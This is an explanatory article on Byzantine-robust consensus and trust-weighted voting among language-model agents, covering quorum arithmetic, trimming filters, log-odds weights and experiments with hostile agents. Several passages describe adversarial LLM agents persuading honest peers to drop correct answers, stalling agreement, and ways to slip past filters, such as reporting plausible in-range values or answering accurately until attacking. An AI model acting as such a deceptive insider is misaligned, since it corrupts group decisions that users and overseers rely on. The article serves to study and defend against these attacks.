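# Trust-weighted voting and Byzantine-robust consensus among language-model agents

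## What do voting rules and fault tolerance protect a group of language models from?

Trust-weighted voting and Byzantine-robust consensus are methods for getting a dependable answer from a group of language models when some of them may be wrong or hostile. Each model is an agent that has its own instructions and memory and sends messages to the others. An aggregation rule, of which majority vote is the most familiar, combines the agents' answers into one. Researchers have borrowed defenses from two older fields. Quorum rules, which set how many agents must back a decision before it counts, come from distributed computing, the study of how separate machines work together. Trust weights, which are numbers that multiply an agent's vote according to how reliable it seems, come from research on reputation. An honest agent follows the protocol and tries to answer correctly, though it may err,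 while a Byzantine agent may behave in any way, including lying.

### One question, three agents, one of them hostile

Suppose agents A, B and C get a math problem whose answer is 12. A and B solve it, but C is hostile and wants the group to answer 15. In a plain vote, C loses two to one, so the group answers 12.

But many groups debate before they vote. In multi-agent debate (Du and colleagues, 2024), each agent first answers alone. In each later round, every agent receives the question again with the others' latest responses, re-examines its own reasoning, and answers again. A round starts only when all agents have finished the previous one. After a set number of rounds, the program running the debate takes a majority vote over the final answers. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) ran three agents for five rounds in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, and Ju, Sun and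 colleagues (2026) ran four agents for three rounds in *Persuasion from Within*.

In round two, A reads C's short, confident derivation of 15, concludes that it must have dropped a term in its own work, and switches its answer. The vote goes two to one for 15, although C still cast only one vote and the program counted correctly.

A hostile agent can do harm through its vote and its messages, and a defense against one may do nothing about the other.

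A vote can change a group's decision only when the other members are close to evenly split. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found an example while auditing their own protocol, in which agents judge whether the evidence supports a claim. Eight honest agents split five to three for "insufficient", and two Byzantine agents voted "support", which tied the vote at five each. The protocol's published tie-break order favored "support", so the group adopted the honest minority's verdict and issued a valid certificate for it. Xu and colleagues fixed this with four lines of code that refuse any decision without a lead of at least one vote. The theorems they had stated about the protocol did not rule out this failure, since all of them held before the repair too.

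Messages are harder to contain. Nilayam and colleagues measured what they call the flip rate, which is the share of problems that every honest agent got right in the opening round but at least one of them got wrong by the end. On the harder problems of a standard math benchmark, the flip rate was 13.6% with three honest copies of Llama-3.1-70B and 30.8% when one of the three was made hostile. The hostile copy had no special training, only a prompt that gave it a plausible wrong answer to defend and told it to argue briefly and not hedge. The two rates don't cover quite the same problems, because three agents must start out right in the first panel and only two in the second, so the size of the gap is approximate. The effect also depends on the model under attack. With GPT-4.1, the rate barely moved on the same math problems (8.7% to 9.1%) but rose from 0.4% to 7.3% on science questions.

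The 13.6% is interesting in its own right. Nobody was lying in that panel, and debate still cost agents right answers they already had.

Ju and colleagues isolate this channel by counting only the honest agents' votes, and a trained insider still greatly lowers the group's accuracy. A vote count can't repair that, however strict. Any defense therefore has to be judged on three separate questions: whether the agents agree, whether they agree on something true, and whether honest agents gave up a right answer along the way. Fault-tolerance theory has a precise answer to the first question.

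### Why three members cannot survive one liar

The theory began with computers that had to agree on a clock time or sensor reading even though some of them might be faulty and report different values to different machines. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved that agreement can be guaranteed if and only if n ≥ 3f+1, where n is the number of computers and f the number of faulty ones. Until then, people generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one fault. The name "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) recast the machines as generals camped around an enemy city, some of them traitors.

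In their version a commander sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. (To combine everyone's opinions, each general takes a turn as commander, and the "order" is that general's own opinion.)

One commander and two lieutenants cannot always reach agreement if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal commander ordered it. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports the order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he must attack again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant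 2 must follow the order he received and retreat. The two loyal lieutenants do opposite things, and no procedure can prevent this, because they never receive the information that would distinguish the two situations. Lamport and colleagues caution against trusting informal arguments of this kind and refer readers to the 1980 paper for the rigorous proof.

The impossibility for three generals with one traitor extends to larger groups. If six generals could cope with two traitors, then three generals could cope with one by each acting out two of the six, since the traitor would control only two of them. But that is impossible, so six generals cannot cope with two traitors.

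With a fourth member, the group can tolerate one traitor. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander told him, then takes the majority of the three values he holds. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant holds two true copies and one false one, so the majority is the true value. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they hold the same three values and reach the same result. If those values have no majority, they all use the same default, such as "retreat." In general, the procedure needs f+1 rounds of messages to tolerate f traitors.

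The 3f+1 requirement depends on a traitor being able to tell different members different things, or to misreport what others told him. Signatures that nobody can forge take that ability away. Two lieutenants who hold contradictory orders signed by the commander know that he is the traitor, so three generals can handle one traitor. A debate in which one trusted program copies the same messages into every agent's context has much the same effect, though an agent can still tell all the others the same lie.

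### The arithmetic of quorums

Signatures are not enough on a network where messages can arrive very late, because members can't tell whether a silent member has failed or is just slow. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presents a protocol for such networks that uses signed messages and still needs 3f+1 members to tolerate f faulty ones. *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Liskov, 2010) clearly explains why, starting with members that simply crash.

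A group needs 2f+1 members to survive f crashes. It must be able to continue without f of them, so it acts once f+1 members have recorded a decision. Any two sets of f+1 members drawn from the 2f+1 share at least one member. A crashed member stops responding but never sends false messages, so one shared member is enough to pass on the earlier decision.

A Byzantine member can deny what it agreed to earlier. If up to f of the n members are Byzantine, any two quorums must therefore share at least f+1 members, so that at least one shared member is honest. The group can't wait for more than n−f replies, because f members may never answer. With n = 3f+1, that makes a quorum of 2f+1, and two such quorums share at least 2(2f+1) − (3f+1) = f+1 members, as required.

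| Kind of fault | Members (n) | Faulty (f) | Quorum (n−f) | Smallest overlap of two quorums | Honest members certain to be in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 (nobody lies) |
| Byzantine | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Byzantine | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Byzantine | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Byzantine | 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose a group has four members, one of them Byzantine, and needs three votes to back a decision. If A, B and C back one decision, any three members who back a conflicting one must include at least two of A, B and C. At most one of those two is Byzantine, so an honest member would have to vote for both decisions, which honest members don't do. With seven members, two of them Byzantine, a decision needs five votes. Any two sets of five voters share at least three members, at least one of whom is honest.

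A quorum of 2f+1 votes is right for a group of exactly 3f+1 members. In a larger group the quorum must exceed (n+f)/2, so ten members with two Byzantine ones need seven votes. The 2f+1 rule would require only five, and two blocs of five can be entirely separate, as in the five-all tie.

Quorums must meet two conflicting requirements, liveness and validity. Liveness means that the group reaches a decision, and a quorum larger than n−f would let silent members block it forever. Validity means that the rules allow the decision. In the Byzantine generals problem, if the commander is loyal, the only valid decision is the order he sent.

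### Agreement on what?

None of this arithmetic depends on whether the members are right. Seven agents that share one false belief make a flawless quorum.

Lamport and colleagues also wanted to guarantee that a few traitors could not lead the loyal generals into a bad plan, but they declined to define "bad plan" because it is hard to formalize. They used majority voting instead, arguing that a few traitors can swing a vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan could be called bad. That argument may be fair for attacking a city, but it fails for a question with a correct answer. If five honest agents give the right answer and three give the same wrong one, two hostile agents can force a tie by voting for the wrong answer.

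If a faulty radar sends a meaningless reading, a Byzantine agreement method can at most ensure that every processor uses the same meaningless reading. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" therefore recommends installing more radars, which only helps if they fail independently. Castro and Liskov also assume independent failures, and to make that assumption plausible they suggest that each machine run a different implementation and operating system, under a different administrator. Agents that run on the same underlying model are less likely to fail independently, so adding more of them gives less protection than adding separate radars.

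A deeper problem is that language models don't fit the classical definition of a loyal member. A loyal general follows the algorithm, even when processing a traitor's messages. Castro and Liskov also require every replica to be deterministic, so that the same state and input always give the same result. Language models usually sample their output with some randomness, and what they write next depends on the text they have just read, including hostile text. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) notes that it is unclear how the classical guarantees translate to such members, and Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found that prompted models can fail to agree even where n ≥ 3f+1 holds. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which establishes that a correct procedure exists, because the procedure a model improvises may not be correct.

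An honest agent that adopts the attacker's answer adds another vote for the attacker, so the effective number of faulty agents, f, can grow during a debate. Four agents with one attacker satisfy 3f+1 at the start. If the attacker persuades one of the others, two of the four votes are bad, and tolerating two would take seven agents.

Byzantine-tolerant computer systems have a small version of this problem. Liskov describes a faulty lead machine that gives some honest machines a false order of requests. The f faulty machines and f honest ones may then all vouch for that order, so a majority can't settle the matter. The protocol instead relies on certificates, which are sets of matching signed messages from 2f+1 machines that anyone can check. Her principle is that "we can trust the group but not the individuals". An agent's argument for the answer 15 has no such certificate, and if it persuades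 the other agents, the group isn't much safer to trust than the individual was.

### Four grades of faulty member

The proof behind 3f+1 holds however Byzantine members behave, whereas an experiment tests only the attackers built for it. Papers on language models use "Byzantine" for very different attackers, so it helps to sort them into four grades.

A weak model follows the protocol but gets things wrong. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, call such members "faulty Byzantine", as opposed to "adversarial Byzantine". Three members are Byzantine in their seven-agent tests, and two of those are simply running a weaker model. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, design only for this kind of fault. They borrow from crash tolerance the rule that 2f+1 agents can tolerate f faults. A mistaken member casts a vote and a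 crashed one doesn't, but the rule still holds because f+1 right votes beat f wrong ones. By their calculation, five agents that each err 5% of the time give a majority that errs about 0.1% of the time. This requires the errors to be independent. If all five agents err on the same questions, the group errs 5% of the time, the same as one agent.

A fixed attacker is hostile but doesn't adapt its approach to what it encounters. In their experiments, Nilayam and colleagues use one that is assigned a wrong answer in advance and told to sound sure. Lee and colleagues use one that always reports full confidence in itself.

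Xu and colleagues compare a "rushing" adversary, which reads the honest agents' messages in each round before writing its own, with a "static" one, which writes without seeing them. Their protocol reached a decision on 72% of tasks against the static adversary and 64% against the rushing one, so the extra information reduced the group's liveness.

The hardest test is an attacker that knows the defense and has been optimized against it. Few experiments include one. In Anand and Pappas's experiments, the Byzantine agents pushed toward extreme values without being told that the honest agents were discarding such values. This filter kept working even beyond the 3f+1 limit, where theory offers no guarantee, but Anand and Pappas note that an attacker proposing values inside the honest range could get past it. The insider that Ju and colleagues trained comes closer to an optimized attacker, since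 it learns from transcripts how the honest agents respond, but its training targets those agents rather than any particular defense.

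## Can language-model agents agree when some of them are faulty?

Since prompted models have to improvise their own procedure for agreement, a fair first test is to give them something trivial to agree on.

### A game with no wrong answer

*Can AI Agents Agree?*, by Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, tests whether a group of agents can agree on a number. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group has to settle on any one of these numbers. In every round, each agent announces a number with a short justification, reads the other announcements, and votes "stop" or "continue". The game ends when at least two thirds of all the agents, including Byzantine ones, vote to stop. If that hasn't happened after 50 rounds, the result is "no consensus". If the group does stop, the result is a "valid consensus" only when all honest agents hold the same number and one of them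 started with it.

With no Byzantine agents, two rounds should be enough. The agents announce their starting numbers, they all see the same list, and any fixed rule, such as "take the lowest", gives them all the same answer. But the agents had no such rule and were told to look at what most agents were proposing, which is little help in the first round, when hardly any two numbers match.

Only 41.6% of 600 runs without a Byzantine agent ended in valid consensus. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, reached it in 67.4% of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The rate fell with group size, from 46.6% for four agents to 33.3% for sixteen.

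The wording of the prompt also mattered, even when no Byzantine agents were present. Groups of the 14B model that were warned the network might contain Byzantine agents reached valid consensus in 59.1% of runs, against 75.4% for groups without the warning, and took about twice as long. Berdoz and colleagues describe the prompt without the warning as leaving out any mention of Byzantine agents, but the version they print includes a statement that there are none and the instruction "trust them!" The 16-point gap is therefore between a warning and a reassurance, and a neutral prompt might fall anywhere in between.

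### Why the groups ran out of time

Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest copies of the 14B model, with 25 runs for each setting. These attackers could propose any number and adapt to the history of the game, but each had to send the same message to everyone. They therefore could not tell different agents different things, which is what makes the Byzantine generals problem so hard. A single attacker was enough to make the success rate collapse. The groups mostly failed to stop at all, which is a liveness failure, and rarely stopped on a bad result.

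The stop rule explains much of this. The eight honest agents have fewer votes to spare as attackers join:

| Byzantine agents | All agents | "Stop" votes required | Honest votes to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

With three or four attackers, one unconvinced honest agent keeps the game going. Forcing a bad result is much harder, because four attackers who all vote "stop" still need four of the eight honest agents to vote with them too early.

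The attackers also had no reason to try to corrupt the answer, because their prompt counted a deadline without agreement as a win and described voting "continue" as usually the best move. The finding that Byzantine agents stall a group but don't corrupt its answer therefore comes partly from the design of the game, where stalling was easy and enough to win. Attackers trying to push a particular number might have failed in more informative ways, but Berdoz and colleagues tested only one Byzantine strategy.

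The prompt for honest agents may have added to the stalling. One rule requires ALL agents to propose the same value, while the winning condition a few lines later covers only the honest ones. An agent that takes the first rule literally will wait for the attackers to agree. Lowering the threshold for stopping from eight votes to six isn't an easy fix, because the four attackers and two hasty honest agents could then end the game.

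Majorities among language models can also be temporary. In classical protocols such as Paxos, a value is permanent once a majority of machines has accepted it. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) gives the example of three agents that answer a math problem with 17, 17 and 13. Two of the three agree on 17, but agents frequently revise their answers as they read each other's reasoning, so the majority may be gone a round later.

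### Larger models agree more easily

A good part of these failures comes from small models. *AgentsNet* (2025) is a benchmark of coordination without hostile agents. On its consensus task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a perfect 1.00, while Llama 4 Scout scored 0.67.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, worked out how the size of the group enters. Their agents choose between two labels that carry no meaning. One agent at a time sees what all the others currently choose, and then chooses again. Let m be the number of agents on the first label minus the number on the second, divided by the size of the group. For nearly every model they tested, the chance that an agent picks the first label is close to

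P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where β, which they call the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the crowd. At β = 0 the agent is flipping a coin. If 30 of 50 agents are on the first label, then m = 0.2, and an agent with β = 2 picks that label 69% of the time.

Even in a unanimous group, each agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N·e^(−2β) dissenting agents at any moment. This number falls below one when β exceeds (ln N)/2, the same threshold that De Marzo and colleagues give for full agreement. The threshold rises with group size, while β falls for most models. The two are equal at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. In larger groups, agreement becomes very unlikely in any reasonable time.

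Agents running on a much newer model still sometimes fail to agree. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, placed 36 agents in a network where each could see only its neighbors' choices. All 36 had to pick the same color to earn anything, but half would earn more if it was red and half if it was blue. ChatGPT 5.6-sol agents reached unanimity in 129 of 180 games. Agents running on six older open models did so in 2 of 1,080 games on the same six set-ups. They did better only in other set-ups, mainly those where messages could reach the whole network.

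Of the 51 games that ChatGPT 5.6-sol failed, 42 were on one kind of network, made of nine tightly linked groups of four agents with few links between groups. An agent there that follows the majority of its neighbors mostly follows its own group, so each group can settle on one color while the network stays split. Failed games typically got stuck like this by round 30, and more rounds would hardly have helped.

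Jones and colleagues attribute the newer model's success largely to its low stubbornness and its strong tendency to follow the majority. These traits help when any answer is acceptable, but they can end a discussion too soon when there is a right answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports 2,677 records of group work with a flawed collective decision. In 1,913 of them, the agents had settled too early or followed the majority without checking the answer. So although agreeable agents avoid the timeouts that stubborn ones run into, they may quickly agree on the attacker's answer.

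### Dropping the highest and lowest values

Anand and Pappas asked whether a classical algorithm could supply the procedure that the models lack. They used a simpler version of the number game and a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. Fifteen honest agents play against a varying number of Byzantine ones, without giving justifications or voting to stop. The game lasts a fixed number of rounds, each agent sees only the numbers from the previous round, and the group succeeds if all honest agents hold the same number at the end. Like Berdoz and colleagues, Anand and Pappas call this "valid consensus", but their condition is weaker because no honest agent needs to have started with that number.

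With 15 honest agents, n ≥ 3f+1 holds for up to seven Byzantine agents, but the models usually failed to agree with far fewer. In one batch, with ten games per setting, they agreed in seven games with no Byzantine agents, one game with two, and three games with four. With six, they never agreed, whether the game lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

The remedy is a filter from the mean-subsequence-reduced (MSR) family. An agent sorts the values it has received, discards the f highest and the f lowest, and uses the rest. In the classical version, it averages the remaining values.

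Suppose four honest agents propose 10, 12, 13 and 14, and one Byzantine agent proposes 50. With f = 1, the filter discards 10 and 50, and the average of the remaining values is 13. The average of all five values is 19.8, which is higher than any honest agent's proposal.

The filter has removed an honest value, 10, along with the false one, because the agent doesn't know which end the attacker is at. Removing values from both ends guarantees that every surviving value, and therefore any average of survivors, lies between two honest values. Suppose a Byzantine value survives. The filter has removed f values at or above it, and at most f−1 of those can come from the other Byzantine agents, so at least one came from an honest agent. The same argument applies to the f values removed at or below it.

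Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012) set out the full procedure in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*. In each round, an agent discards the f highest and f lowest values it received from the others and averages the rest with its own. If every agent hears every other and n > 3f, the honest agents' values converge and stay within their initial range. This holds even if the attackers collude, know the algorithm and see everyone's current value. Three agents aren't enough to tolerate one fault, because each receives two values, discards both and keeps its original value.

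*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) uses a form of the filter called W-MSR (weighted MSR), designed for networks in which agents hear only their neighbors. An agent discards up to F values higher than its own and up to F lower (F is the same allowance as f), but never its own value. It may give the remaining values unequal weights. In the example, the agent that holds 10 has no lower values to discard, so it drops only the 50 and, with equal weights, moves to 12.25. The other three honest agents move to 13. If the attacker keeps sending 50, the gap between the highest and lowest honest values shrinks from 4 to less than 0.2 after two rounds.

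### How good is the evidence for the filter?

In Anand and Pappas's setup, a program applies the filter, and the language model then sees only the surviving values and picks its next number rather than averaging them. With the filter, the fifteen honest agents agreed in about 100% of games, at 30 games per setting, even with more attackers than the bound n ≥ 3f+1 allows.

Thirty games is a small sample. Thirty successes out of thirty are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 89%, and the ten out of ten in the side experiments with one as low as about 72%. Without the filter, success rates with two attackers ranged from 10% to 70% between batches. The filter's advantage is still far too large to be due to chance, but the finer comparisons between settings are not very reliable.

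The filter also needs a value for f, the number of attackers, which a real defender can only guess. So Anand and Pappas fixed f at six while the true number of attackers was zero, two or four. Groups with the filter agreed in all ten games at each of these numbers, while groups without it agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of games, respectively.

The first of those comparisons is surprising because the filter took the group from 60% to 100% when it contained no Byzantine agents. With 15 agents and f = 6, the filter discards twelve values and leaves each agent only the middle two or three, which makes agreement easier whether or not any agents are Byzantine. Some of the filter's benefit therefore comes from reducing the scatter among honest but erratic models.

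Anand and Pappas didn't test the more dangerous mistake of setting f, the assumed number of faulty agents, too low. If two attackers report 50 and f is still 1, trimming the lowest and highest values from 10, 12, 13, 14, 50 and 50 leaves 12, 13, 14 and 50. Their average is 22.25, which is outside the honest agents' range of 10 to 14, so the range guarantee no longer holds.

The filter worked beyond the limit partly because the attackers, unaware of it, kept proposing the extreme values that it removes. The limit also fits this game poorly, because these attackers broadcast one value to all. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, call such an agent "malicious", a weaker kind of adversary than a Byzantine one. They note that W-MSR can tolerate as many as ⌈n/2⌉−1 malicious agents, so an honest majority is enough, and 15 honest agents could withstand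 up to 14 attackers. The filter's success against more than seven attackers is therefore less surprising than it looks, though this guarantee, too, is for agents that compute averages.

An attacker is harder to handle when its value falls within the honest range. If the attacker in the example reports 10 instead of 50, the sorted values are 10, 10, 12, 13 and 14. The filter removes one 10 and the 14, and the remaining values average 11.7 instead of 13. The attacker has lowered the result, though it can't push it below 10.

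If the agents averaged, an attacker couldn't prevent agreement, since the theorem holds whatever values the attackers send. Language models that choose a number by reading a list have no such protection. An attacker could try to keep the honest agents switching between two plausible numbers, but Anand and Pappas didn't test this. Results from a separate number game are not encouraging. Ju and colleagues found that W-MSR raised the consensus rate only from 24% to 37% against an attacker that played extreme values, and from 14% to 23% against a trained insider.

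### When agents hear only their neighbors

Groups often limit which agents read each other's messages, since each message takes time and money to read. The filter then needs enough links between agents. Vaidya and colleagues proved that, roughly, for any f agents set aside as possibly faulty and any two separate camps among the rest, at least one camp must have a member that hears from at least f+1 of the remaining agents outside its own camp. Otherwise, each camp can dismiss everything from outside as possibly false.

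Anand and Pappas checked every possible division of one such network and found that it met the condition for up to four attackers but not for five. With up to four, the language models agreed most of the time without any filter, and the filter added little, possibly only because there was little left to improve. With more than four, agreement became less common. Anand and Pappas describe this network as densely connected, so the result doesn't carry over to sparse ones.

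Theory shows that in sparser networks, a defense against faulty agents can itself cause a liveness failure. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight agents in two groups of four, where each agent hears everyone in its own group and two agents in the other. Suppose one group holds the value 10, the other holds 40, and the filter allows for two faults. Every agent sees exactly two values from the other group, treats them as extreme, and discards both. No agent ever changes its value, even though none is faulty. Agents running ChatGPT 5.6-sol got stuck in the same way in the network of small groups, but there the cause was that they followed their neighbors.

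A designer can't easily check a large network for this weakness. Lee and Panagou note that determining how robust a network is in this sense is coNP-complete, and no known method stays fast as networks grow. They instead build networks by a method that guarantees the most robustness for the fewest links. The problem doesn't arise in an ordinary debate, where every agent reads every message.

### Text has no highest and lowest

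The filter needs values it can rank, but most language-model outputs have no natural order. If three agents answer Paris, Lyon and Marseille, the filter has no highest or lowest answer to discard. Multiple-choice options have letters, but their order is arbitrary. If the filter dropped A and D as the extremes, shuffling the options would change which answers it kept.

One could turn each answer into a point in space, as software for comparing texts does, and discard the points farthest from the rest. But this could discard honest answers that are unusual, and the guarantee about the range has no obvious counterpart here. A number between 12 and 14 is a reasonable compromise between agents that said 12 and 14, but there may be no reasonable answer between two different proofs or diagnoses.

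A filter that discards extreme values is useful for thermometers, or for agents that estimate a price, because the middle of the honest range is a sensible result. It can fail when a question has one right answer, because an answer's closeness to the others is then no evidence that it is true. If five agents answer a math problem with 10, 12, 13, 14 and 50, the filter discards 50 whether it is an attacker's lie or the only correct answer. Lee and colleagues therefore still filter answers, but have each agent score the answers it receives for quality, so that the filter no longer depends on numerical order.

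## When should one agent's vote count for more than another's?

An agent's accuracy is better evidence of whether its answer is true than the answer's distance from the other answers, which is poor evidence. A group that knows how accurate its members are can give more weight to the votes of the more accurate ones.

### Equal votes

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a group choosing by majority between two options, one of them right. Each voter picks the right one with probability p, independently of the others. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% if p is above one half and falls toward zero if p is below it. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 64.8% of the time with three voters, 68.3% with five and about 98% with 101.

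Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that all voters are equally accurate, but agents in a group seldom are. Suppose a group has one strong agent that is right 90% of the time and four weak agents that are each right 60% of the time. With equal votes, the group is right if the strong agent and at least two weak ones are right (0.9 × 0.821), or if the strong agent is wrong and at least three weak ones are right (0.1 × 0.475). The group is therefore right 78.6% of the time, less often than the strong agent alone.

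### Why the best weight is ln(p/(1−p))

Suppose A and B are equally likely to be right before the vote, and the strong agent votes for A while all four weak agents vote for B. The strong agent is nine times as likely to vote for A when A is right as when B is right, so its vote multiplies the odds in favor of A by 9. Each weak vote multiplies the odds in favor of B by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and four independent ones multiply them by 1.5⁴, or about 5.06. The odds are therefore 9 to 5.06 in favor of A, a probability of 64%, so the group should choose A.

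In general, an agent that is right with probability p contributes a factor of p/(1−p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets the weight

w = ln(p/(1−p))

and the option with the larger total is the more probable one. No rule can do better than to pick the more probable option every time, which is why these weights are optimal. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, set out this rule. It assumes that the options start out equally likely, that the agents' accuracies are known, and that the votes are independent. Language models trained on similar data often break the last assumption.

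In the example, the strong agent's weight is ln 9 = 2.20 and each weak agent's is ln 1.5 = 0.41. The four weak agents have a combined weight of 1.62, so they can never outvote the strong one. The group is right 90% of the time, as often as the strong agent alone.

An agent's weight depends only on its own accuracy, but its influence depends on the company it keeps. Shapley and Grofman's own example has two voters who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. One of the best voters alone scores 90%, an equal vote scores 87.7%, and the weighted vote scores 92.7%. The two strong voters decide whenever they agree, and the three weak ones settle the matter when they don't. (Shapley and Grofman print the weights as 0.954 and 0.176, which are base-10 logarithms mislabeled as natural ones. This does no harm, since only the ratios matter.)

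The weights needn't be exact either, because many sets of weights let the same coalitions win. In the group with one strong agent, any estimate of its accuracy above 83.5% lets it decide every vote. If the group underestimates that accuracy as 80%, four unanimous weak agents can overrule the strong one, and the group's accuracy falls only from 90% to 89%.

Adding a weaker model to a much stronger one can raise or lower accuracy. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, studied pairs of models that answer each question many times and pool their answers, with a weight on the weaker model's. Pooling can correct the stronger model on questions that only the weaker one gets right, but it can also lose questions that only the stronger one gets right. The second group is larger than the first by exactly the gap in accuracy. For independent models that are right 90% and 60% of the time,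 the second group is 36% of questions and the first is 6%. Leaving aside questions that both models get right or both get wrong, pooling helps this pair only if the fraction of the first group it corrects is more than six times the fraction of the second group it loses.

Ali tested a formula based on this idea with ten open-weight models. After fitting it to one science benchmark, Ali found a rank correlation between predicted and actual gains of 0.51 on a second science benchmark and 0.84 on a set of digital forensics tasks.

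### One hostile agent with most of the weight

Nitzan and Paroush's theory concerns people with "identical objectives" and different abilities, so it doesn't cover a capable agent that is hostile. If the strong agent always votes for the wrong answer, the weighted group is always wrong. With equal votes, the group would still be right whenever at least three of the four weak agents are right, which happens 47.5% of the time.

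If the agent holding 58% of the weight is hostile, the group is unsafe, even though one hostile agent among five satisfies n ≥ 3f+1. Bridgman, in *The weighted Byzantine Agreement Problem*, restates the classical limit for weighted groups, requiring that the faulty members hold less than a third of the total weight, however many there are. Three hostile agents among the four weak ones would be within this limit, because they would hold only 32% of the weight despite being a majority of the group, and the strong agent would still decide every vote.

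Concentrated weight also threatens liveness. *How Hard is Asynchronous Weight Reassignment?* (2023) gives the condition under which a group that needs more than half of the total weight to act can survive f crashes: its f heaviest members together must hold less than half of the weight. The group of five fails this test even for f = 1, because the other four agents can never assemble a majority of the weight if the strong agent goes silent.

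Many blockchains also weight votes, usually in proportion to what each participant has invested. *Swiper* (2023) mentions speculation that participants with more at stake are less likely to attack the system. No similar argument supports weighting votes by accuracy, because an accurate agent may still be hostile, and a capable attacker has good reason to answer accurately until it attacks.

### What a cap costs and what it buys

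A simple protection is to limit how much weight any one agent can have. The table below shows the effect on the group of five, with each weak agent's vote counted as 1.

| Strong agent's weight | Its share of the total | Weak agents needed to overrule it | Group accuracy if it is honest | Group accuracy if it is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 (optimal) | 58% | impossible | 90.0% | 0% |
| 3 | 43% | all four | 89.0% | 13.0% |
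| 1 (equal votes) | 20% | three | 78.6% | 47.5% |
| 0 (excluded; coin toss for ties) | 0% | none | 64.8% | 64.8% |

Any weight between 2 and 4 gives the same results as 3, and any weight between 0 and 2 gives the same results as 1. Lowering the strong agent's weight from above 4 to 3 reduces accuracy by only one percentage point and lets the group reach decisions if that agent stops responding. But it gives little protection against a hostile strong agent, which still wins 87% of the time. Bringing the strong agent's share of the vote below Bridgman's limit of one third reduces accuracy by 11 points.

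Which row is best depends on how likely the strong agent is to be hostile. If that chance is q, and a hostile agent always votes wrong, then its vote is right with probability 0.9 × (1−q), and the log-odds formula applies to this lower figure. The optimal weight is above 4 only if q is below about 7%. A weight of 3 is best between 7% and 23%, and equal votes are best between 23% and 44%. Above 44%, the agent is more likely to be wrong than right, so even excluding it is better than giving it an equal vote. The formula therefore supports capping an agent's weight when the group might have misjudged its motives.

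Some limit on weights is necessary anyway, since the formula gives infinite weight to an agent with a perfect record (p = 1). Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, keep the reliability behind each weight between 0.05 and 0.95. The maximum weight is then ln 19 ≈ 2.94, or about seven weak votes. This prevents infinite weights, but the strong agent would still decide every question in the group of five.

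*POIROT* (2026) uses a tighter scheme, in which agents vote on which part of a failed system was to blame. Each agent's weight lies between β and β + 0.5, where β can be anything from 0 to 0.5. With five agents and β = 0.5, no agent can hold more than a third of the total weight, but with β = 0, one agent could in principle hold all of it.

Concentrating voting weight can hurt a group even when everyone is honest. Liquid democracy lets people delegate their votes, and *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) describes how a few "super-voters" gathered enormous weight in real trials. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) recounts a theoretical result that a broad class of delegation schemes will sometimes concentrate power enough to reduce accuracy, even if voters delegate only to more competent people. For example, 100 voters who are each right 60% of the time and one who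 is right 90% of the time reach about 98% accuracy with equal votes, but only 90% if all 100 delegate to the best voter. Log-odds weights avoid this mistake because six weak voters who agree outweigh the strong one.

### When there are more than two options

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extended the optimal weight to questions with K possible answers:

w = ln((K−1)p/(1−p))

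They call the resulting rule Optimal Weight and prove that no other rule is more accurate if the agents' errors are independent and each agent's wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options. They shuffle the options before asking the agents, to meet the second condition.

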